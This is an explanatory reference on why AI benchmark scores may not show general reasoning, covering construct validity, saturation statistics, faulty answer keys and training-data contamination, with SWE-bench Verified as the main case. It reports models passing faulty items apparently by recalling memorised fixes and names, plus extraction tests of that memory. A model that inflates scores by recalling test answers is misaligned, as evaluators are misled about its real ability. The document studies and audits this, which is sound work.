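# Why benchmark scores may fail to show general reasoning in unevenly skilled language models

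## What does a benchmark score measure, and what is it taken to show?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce its own, such as answers to questions, software and solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers compare models mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments read them. When scores rise from year to year, many readers conclude that models are getting better at general reasoning, meaning solving many kinds of problems, including kinds that nobody prepared the model for. Researchers disagree about how far the scores support that conclusion.

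### How a benchmark works

Benchmark builders call a single question or task an item. Here is one in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems:

> A shop sells pencils in packs of 12. Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?

The correct answer to this item is 39. A program sends the question to the model, extracts the final number from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of items that match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. The program doesn't check the working, so a model that multiplied and subtracted gets the same credit as one that had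 memorised "39" from a web page.

A benchmark score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. If a model solves a task on 75 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 98 percent of the time and succeed on all three about 42 percent of the time. Either figure could be reported as the model's score. Scoring rules can also reject good answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking item on which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The solution was better for the customer, but the model failed the item.

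A harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. For a word problem, it can be a few lines of code. For a task such as repairing a bug in a large program, it has to let the model open files, edit them and run tests. Anthropic points out that the resulting score measures the model and the harness together. This is true to a small extent even of GSM8K, whose creators gave their own model a calculator, so a model without one takes a slightly different test.

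Some benchmarks make all their items public. Outsiders can then check the answer key for mistakes, but the items can also end up in the training data of later models, which researchers call contamination. Other benchmarks have a test set that only the organisers can see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme is meant to prevent models from being exposed to the test data in advance.

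### From a score to general reasoning

Suppose a model answers 95 percent of the pencil-type problems correctly. Getting from there to "this model is good at reasoning" takes three steps:

1. From these items to other items of the same kind. This step fails if the model met the test items, or close copies of them, during training.
2. From items of that kind to the ability named on the label, in this case mathematical reasoning. This step fails if a model can get the answers in some other way, or if the items cover only a corner of the ability.
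3. From that ability to general reasoning. This step fails if a model's abilities are so uneven that strength in one says little about the rest.

Ordinary statistics can help in judging whether a benchmark result extends to similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which analyses the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, separates benchmark accuracy, the performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Some pairs of models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, so a gap on a leaderboard may not hold on new questions of the same kind.

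More questions and tighter error bars do not help establish that performance on a benchmark's items reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates this with an imaginary coding benchmark whose builders copied the items from a popular tutorial site. The benchmark passes every consistency check, and its rankings barely change from run to run. But the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site, so the test measures memory of particular solutions.

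### Why an exam tells us more about a person

People reason from exam results in the same three steps, and they are usually right. A school that admits a pupil for doing well in a mathematics exam expects that pupil to cope with physics too. One reason this works is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have found since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. The other reason is that practice time is short. A pupil can't memorise every word problem in print, so the easiest way to pass is to learn the method.

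The exam loses some of its value when people get around that limit. Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites research on IQ tests in which coaching raised scores on the coached tasks but made the test a worse predictor of performance on other tasks.

Neither reason carries over to a language model automatically. Its training data can hold more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so learning answers, or tricks that suit one particular test, may be no harder than learning the method. The correlation between abilities is also a finding about people, who have similar brains and broadly similar childhoods, so researchers have to measure it again across models. Model scores on different benchmarks do rise and fall together, which is among the better evidence for the optimistic reading, although researchers dispute the cause. Chess is the standard warning, because a chess program can only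 play chess, whereas we would expect a human grandmaster to be good at other things that take thought.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for constructs, their term for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The pencil item is therefore a valid test of reasoning only if better reasoning is what makes the right answer more likely. If having seen the answer makes it more likely instead, the test is invalid, even if its results are stable.

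A benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators to first state the claim and decide whether it concerns a criterion, roughly an outcome that one can check directly, or a construct. "Solves grade-school word problems" is close to a criterion, while "reasons logically" is a construct and needs much more evidence. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K in a similar way. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination has probably helped raise scores and want greater clarity where people stretch the result to "logical reasoning".

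That verdict is a worked example within a larger review. Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, for keywords. They then used a small language model to discard irrelevant papers and had people check the rest, which left 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these using the same questionnaire about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

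| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| A contested definition (among benchmarks that give one) | 47.8% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Items chosen partly for that reason | a further 27.0% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
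| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |

Nearly half the benchmarks came with no argument that they measure what their name suggests. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two people who independently reviewed 46 of the papers agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A test can be valid even if its builders don't argue for its validity, but readers then have to judge for themselves whether its items measure the ability it names. Official guidance is also still new, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

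In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether capability labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. Among the rest, benchmarks with different labels often agreed on rankings as well as benchmarks with the same label.

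They then used individual answers to fit two statistical models for each pair of benchmarks. One gives every language model a single ability, and the other gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two predicted answers they had set aside, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved AUC by 0.011 on average when the pair was one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. So separate abilities helped no more when the labels differed than when they matched. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks (refusal means declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did.

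This could mean that the labels have little to do with what the benchmarks measure. It could also mean that one broad ability drives performance on both kinds of test, in which case the benchmarks measure something real under several names. Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't account for such a dominant dimension, so it can't show which explanation is right. But it is evidence against treating a "reasoning" score as a measure of reasoning in particular.

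### The case against "general" benchmarks

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to the context it came from. They compare benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" to the museum in the Sesame Street storybook that inspired the paper's title. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

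Much of Raji and colleagues' evidence concerns how builders chose the tasks. For GLUE, a leading language benchmark of the time, the builders collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward file formats. Raji and colleagues say that a test of general language ability would take its tasks from a theory of that ability. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues think that adding tasks would not make such a benchmark a test of general ability. They would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined jobs and study broader abilities by other means, such as purpose-built test suites, analysis of errors, and removing parts of a system to find out what each contributes.

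Finiteness can't be the whole problem. An opinion poll of a thousand people is finite too, and it works because pollsters know which population they are sampling and draw from it more or less at random. With reasoning, nobody has the list to draw from. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, provide notation that makes the gap easy to see. Write $f_M(t)$ for the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, and $Q$ for the probability distribution over all the tasks the model might face. The generality of the model is its expected performance over that distribution:

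$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

A benchmark score is only an aggregate of $f_M(t)$ over a fixed subset of tasks, $S$. It is a good guide to $E_G(M)$ only to the extent that $S$ represents $Q$, and there is no agreed $Q$ for "problems of many kinds". Dhar and colleagues still think generality is the right thing to measure, but they reject the beliefs that some fixed set of tasks will stay representative and that a hidden property called intelligence lies behind the scores. Without those beliefs, evaluators have to test broadly to establish breadth, because they cannot infer it from an impressive result on a few hard puzzles.

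### Fodor's argument, and how its evidence has aged

Fodor extends the case to the reasoning models of early 2025 and concludes that benchmark performance is "highly unsuitable" as a measure of generalisable competence. One reason Fodor gives is over-fitting. Models can memorise public test items or learn statistical regularities peculiar to one benchmark, and model developers choose designs and training data with the scores in mind. Fodor also questions the relevance of the scores. A task that requires intelligence in a person may not require it in a machine, and few benchmark builders show that high scores correlate with good performance on practical work. Fodor cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models, most of whom doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

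The remaining evidence is a collection of failures, and it is the most outdated. On the SciEval benchmark, GPT-4 scored 65 percent on published physics questions but 26 percent on newly generated ones. It also scored zero on two of five variants of a test about other people's false beliefs, while getting nearly everything right on slightly different versions. ChatGPT made mistakes on arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant information, and BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on the presence of words like "all" and "some" to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These results show that a model can score highly even when its ability is brittle. But several generations of successors have replaced these models, so the results are not evidence about the leading models of 2026.

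FrontierMath is a private set of problems written by mathematicians. Its answers are numbers, so Fodor suggested that a model might reach them through complex but superficial heuristics for guessing. This doubt is also outdated, because AI systems have since produced complete proofs of open problems, and a proof cannot be guessed. The complaint that benchmarks are remote from practical work has weakened too. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs that users reported in real software projects, rose from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a single year. But that benchmark is public, so the objection about over-fitting fully applies to it.

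Fodor's observation about GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has held up better. Experts scored 65 percent on GPQA, and non-experts with internet access scored 34 percent. The experts' lead was much greater on the hardest questions, but the models of the time did about as well on those as on the easier ones. Fodor took this as a sign that models were not answering the way people do. Models have since passed the experts' 65 percent, but when NIST estimated how difficult each question in a GPQA subset was for its 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. NIST notes that the writers' labels may be a poor guide even to what people find hard. If the labels are sound, a model that gets the hard questions right may still miss ones an expert would call easy, which an examiner used to human candidates would not expect.

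## What can still be learned from a benchmark that models have nearly maxed out?

The leading models now answer almost all the questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, correctly. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page were 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent. The subset has 198 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, so first and third place are about one and a half questions apart (the half presumably comes from averaging several runs). Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

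A score near the ceiling is a poor measure because few unsolved questions remain, random variation is large compared with the gaps between models, and mistakes in the answer key become important.

### Few questions, much noise

A model that scores 93 percent on a 198-question test missed 14 questions. A rival that misses only seven makes half as many errors, but its score is just 3.5 points higher. It is unclear whether that gap is evidence of a real difference between the models.

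Another selection of similar questions would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{198}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, if their errors are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.6 points. The 95 percent interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is about plus or minus 5 points. The 3.5-point lead falls inside it.

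In absolute terms, noise is smaller near the ceiling. The standard error on this test would be about 3.6 points for a model scoring 50 percent. But that model could still gain 50 points, while a model at 93 percent could gain only seven.

Treating the models as independent overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because both were tested on the same questions. If the questions happen to be hard, both scores drop and the difference stays roughly the same. An item-by-item comparison counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose each model missed 14 questions, including ten that both missed. Their results then differ on only eight questions, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{8}/198$, or 1.4 points, and the interval narrows to about plus or minus 2.8 points.

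That is a large gain in precision, but it also shows how little evidence is left. If two models disagree on eight questions, one of them has to be right on all eight for the difference to pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A 7 to 1 split falls short because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time. The models get the same result on the other 190 questions, so those don't help show which one is better.

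Differences in how people run the test can also change a model's score by more than the gaps between top models. LabIndex lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Vals AI lists the same model at 95.45 percent. That difference is larger than the one between first and third place in Vals AI's ranking.

### When the answer key is wrong

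Suppose that ten of the 198 answer keys, about 5 percent, are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would be marked wrong on those ten and score 94.9 percent. A higher score is, if anything, a bad sign, because the model must have matched at least one wrong key by luck, by making the same mistake as the question writer, or by having seen the key.

Errors in the answer key matter much less for lower-scoring models. Ten errors could explain most of the misses for a model that misses 14 questions, but only about a tenth for a model that misses half the questions, or about 99.

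LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8 percent of GPQA Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. The top model on Vals AI's page missed only nine questions, so if the estimate is right, it matched the answer key on at least seven invalid ones. Some of these may only be ambiguous, so the matches don't necessarily mean the model had seen the answers. Still, the last few points on this test don't measure scientific knowledge alone.

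Epoch AI's FrontierMath had far more errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42 percent of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Experts had vetted the originals, but thorough checking is slow because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

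If each of those errors made the listed answer impossible to reach, a perfect solver would have scored only 58 percent on the old version. Models therefore had less room to improve than their scores suggested. A wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, so such errors probably distort the scores more than the ranking. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 already scored about 88 percent on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, which leaves roughly five of the 43 problems unsolved.

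The problem statement can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page lists a public problem with a faulty statement among its earlier fixes. Several models had been correctly answering the problem as printed.

### How common is saturation?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew mainly on 61 reports that major developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025, keeping benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. They analysed 14 properties related to saturation, such as a benchmark's age, its number of items, who wrote the items and whether the test data were public.

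Their definition has two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead, as happened on the first ARC-AGI test. To put a number on saturation, they take the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the standard error of the difference between them, $SE_\Delta$, and compute

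$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

An index near 1 means that the gap between first and fifth place is tiny compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth 98.2, which gives an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or more.

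"Nearly half" is a rough figure, though. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score, so their index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, not how close they are to the maximum. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top models score around 79 percent, a pattern that Akhtar and colleagues themselves say suggests stagnation.

The index also depends on how they estimate noise. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as about 22. With the full 500, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which they would call low. When they used full item counts for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3 percent stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so comparisons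 between benchmarks are more reliable than the total. The scores are also dated, with a best GPQA Diamond result of 87.7 percent.

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9 percent among those released in the past 24 months to 54.5 percent among those more than 60 months old, but this trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues put all the factors into one regression, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the index, which falls as more items reduce the standard error. Citation counts made no clear difference after accounting for age, and neither did the choice between multiple-choice and free-form answers.

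### Does leakage cause saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and that hiding the test data made no visible difference to saturation. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, hidden tests should saturate more slowly than public ones. At face value, the second finding counts against leakage as the main cause.

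But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count would not have shown a benefit from secrecy at the usual 5 percent threshold, because four benchmarks drawn at random from a set of 60 with 29 saturated would include no saturated ones about 6 percent of the time. The finding about experts is weak for a different reason. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age remains a confounding factor.

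Benchmarks that regularly add new questions are a little more informative, since recent questions are less likely to be in a model's training data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, yet they had high or very high scores on the index. The top models' scores on a benchmark can be close together even when no answers have leaked.

Benchmarks can also saturate without any leakage. If models keep getting better at a skill, they will eventually max out any fixed test of it, including one whose questions have stayed private. Developers can also train models for a known type of question without having the test questions themselves. Saturation alone is therefore not evidence that questions leaked, and we shouldn't expect secrecy to prevent it. Secrecy can still be worthwhile because it guards against scores inflated by leaked questions.

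### Retired tests

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Changes to the Intelligence Index, a single score that Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks, illustrate this pace. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company had removed three widely used benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, two tests of tool use, with harder successors that better distinguish the best models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. It also corrected answer keys in a document-reading test and changed the grading of a coding test so that slow but correct programs no longer count as failures.

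The index has since changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists nine tests in version 5.0 and 14 "legacy evaluations". The 14 include both successors introduced in June and the document-reading test with the corrected keys. Not every test on the list was saturated, since newer editions or harder subsets replaced some of them. But because the tests change so much, a model's score on one version of the index can't be compared directly with another model's score on a later version.

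A benchmark that replaces a nearly maxed-out one can be too hard to distinguish between models, because scores that are all close to zero separate them no better than scores that are all close to 100. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 per problem.

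### A percentage point is not a unit of ability

A percentage point on a benchmark doesn't stand for a fixed amount of ability. The amount depends on which questions the builders happened to include, so the slope of scores over time doesn't reliably measure the speed of progress, though people often read it that way.

If 40 of the 100 questions on a geometry test needed the same trick, a model that learned it would gain 40 points, which would look like a breakthrough on a graph. If only four questions needed the trick, the same improvement would add four points and look like slow progress.

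The significance of a gain also depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 50 to 60 percent has cut its errors by a fifth, while one that goes from 95 to 99 percent has cut them by four fifths. A simple statistical model of testing treats all questions as equally hard and measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, the step from 95 to 99 is about four times as long as the step from 50 to 60. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the true ratio could be quite different, and near the top some of the apparent gain may come only from matching errors in the answer key.

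A score curve that flattens at 95 percent is poor evidence that progress has slowed. A steep rise is also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but nobody can say whether that was more progress than the last ten points on GPQA Diamond. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are designed to make such gains comparable by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Single scores are still useful for roughly ranking models and for recording when a model first passed a given test.

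### What a full score still records

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks people worry too much about saturation. "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast, even if models max it out on the day of release, because people then know what their vague impression of progress amounts to. Burnham's example of a durable test is GPQA, which came out in late 2023 and which Burnham thinks was not really saturated until about two years later.

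A nearly maxed-out benchmark can still show how far models have improved on it. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 38.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25 percent. LabIndex puts the accuracy of expert validators at 81.3 percent. A margin of error of 5 points makes it impossible to rank the top models, but it can't explain the rise from GPT-4's score to 95 percent. The test can also still rank smaller and cheaper models that have not reached the ceiling.

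Epoch AI developed the MirrorCode benchmark with the evaluation group METR. Each task gives an AI system the documentation of a command-line program and lets it run the program, but not see the source code. The system must then write a new program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, who built most of the benchmark, meant it to be very hard, but found that models could already do many of the tasks before its release. One of these was to reproduce a converter for the Markdown text format whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do this, though he calls the estimate extremely speculative. A task that all the best models complete doesn't help in choosing between them, but it does show that they can do something earlier models could not.

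Evaluators can also learn more from the same items by measuring something besides average accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* argues this using CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. The paper's suggestions include measuring reliability, efficiency and performance on tasks unlike those in the original set. To illustrate reliability, suppose two models both average 95 percent. One always fails the same 5 percent of items, while the other has a 5 percent chance of failing each item on each attempt. If evaluators run the test five times and count only the items a model gets right every time, the first still scores 95 percent, but the second drops to about 77 percent.

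Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation as neutral. They write that it can mean models have mastered the task, if the benchmark is valid. But 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a flawed test the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. Burnham is "pretty sure" that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can also answer other questions of the same kind. GPQA Diamond's questions are public, however, so some of the rise in scores from 39 to 95 percent could come from training on them.

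## How do test questions get into training data, and what do they do to scores?

Test questions mostly get into training data by accident, since developers train language models on text from across the public web, which includes public benchmarks. The questions can appear as exact copies, which software finds fairly easily, or as differently worded problems with the same solution, which it mostly misses. There is now good evidence of both kinds of contamination, but their effect on scores is harder to determine and differs a lot between benchmarks.

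### How items get in

Test questions get into training data most directly when web crawlers collect copies of them. Researchers post benchmarks online for others to use, and people reprint the items in papers and blog posts. Anthropic found that some answers to BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can track down obscure facts online, had leaked onto the web, and it had no easy way to identify them. To estimate how much its model Claude Mythos Preview had memorised, the company gave it the questions with web search and extended reasoning switched off, and it got 24.0 percent right. The model deduced the answer in some of its longer replies, so Anthropic considers the 15.1 percent it got right in short replies a better upper limit on memorisation.

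Test questions are often built from material that was already online. MMMU-Pro, a test with images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large fraction of the test's images in its training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. Deleting every copy of the benchmark would not have removed them. Anthropic couldn't work out how much training on these images had helped the model, so it published no MMMU-Pro score.

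Coding benchmarks have the same problem because their builders usually take items from public software projects. Restricting a test to projects newer than the model helps, but programmers copy old code into new projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) checked three older models on 580 code repositories (project folders with their history) from after the models' reported training cutoffs. Depending on the model, between 68 and 82 of the repositories showed statistical signs of memorisation. At the 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 29.

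Developers can also contaminate training data by using models to write it. A common method is to have a model rephrase existing text. If the text is a test item, or a forum post that solves one, a model trained on the new version learns the same solution in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that developers now often produce such rephrasings deliberately and at scale.

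Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show that it raised the score. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer texts of CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then changed 100 questions so that they had different right answers, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all did better on the altered questions than on the originals, so they were probably not relying on remembered answers.

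### What word-matching filters miss

Before training, developers usually search their data for test items and remove what they find. The standard tool is the n-gram filter, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A 13-gram filter removes training text that shares any run of 13 consecutive words with a test item.

The item about Maya's pencils from the start of this reference has 24 words, so it contains 12 runs of 13 words, and a web page that copies it contains all 12. If someone changes Maya's name to Sara, three runs still match and the filter catches the page. If they also change the pencils to pens, no runs match, so the page goes into the training data even though the problem is otherwise identical and the answer is still 39.

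Shorter runs catch more of these edits but also flag unrelated text, since phrases like "how many does she have left" appear on many harmless pages. Developers have not agreed on a length. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the methods that developers have disclosed and found runs from 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details. For many newer releases, developers don't mention filtering or they refer readers to an older report.

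### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination in a benchmark that developers were using to promote their leading models. Each of its 500 items is a real problem that someone reported, and someone else fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if the repaired program passes tests that the model isn't shown. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench and dropping the faulty ones. But the reports, human fixes and tests were public, as were years of discussion about the projects.

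On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two connected reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI had noticed that the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. It audited 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 items, or 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited items, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one item passes only if the solution includes a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One item's tests cover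 three bugs, though its description covers only one. The rest of the faulty items had various other problems. Because OpenAI audited only items that o3 had not solved consistently, the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty items make up 16.4 percent of it.

A model that has seen the original fix has an advantage on these items because the fix may reveal the unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

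OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to extract memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each item's description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to vary its prompts. A judge model rated how much new detail the replies contained, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some items. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change, including its line numbers, when given only the item's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that some of the items were in the models' training data. OpenAI didn't report how many, so the test doesn't show how much of the models' scores came from memory.

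In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models the description of each item a piece at a time, without the code. Human experts checked the replies for details that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65 percent of items. That figure includes cases where the model named the right file, which it might do without having seen the item if it knows Django well. On more than 18 percent of items, the models recalled part of the fix or the tests, which is much harder to explain unless they had seen the item before.

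Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by renaming files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the code and rewriting the part around the bug. They checked that the program still behaved the same and still had the bug. GPT-5.4-mini's score dropped from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, GPT 5.1's from 44.6 to 36.2, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8 to 66.8. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost the most, 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the decline, and rewording the bug report alone made almost no difference.

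The disguise may have lowered scores by making the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 items from after its release, and it solved 17.27 percent with or without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 17.27 percent is only 19 items. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by a quarter, roughly as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer items, a difference small enough for random variation to hide. The disguise also removes knowledge that most people would consider legitimate. A programmer with ten years of Django experience would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. Even without the help of that knowledge, each model kept roughly three quarters or more of its original score.

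The best evidence that models' scores reflect more than memorisation comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 13.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated how likely each solution was to come from memory and removed the problems that looked memorised. At its reference setting, which removed 8 to 15 percent of each of three SWE-bench versions, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and the evidence is persuasive for the lead over Opus 4.6.

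It is less persuasive for the score itself. If all 82 faulty items had been impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would have been 83.6 percent. The model scored 93.9 percent, so it passed at least 51 of them. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from conventions in the surrounding code, and some of the items may have been only difficult, since OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible". But a model could also remember that a function has to be called `get_annotation` and write the rest from scratch, which would be hard to detect by searching for copied code.

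Newer models can reproduce far more than a function name. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests agents on building whole programs from a specification, and measures copying by comparing runs of 12 tokens (words and symbols of code). If $G_{12}$ is the collection of such runs in the model's code and $R_{12}$ the collection in the original program, the share of the model's code that matches is

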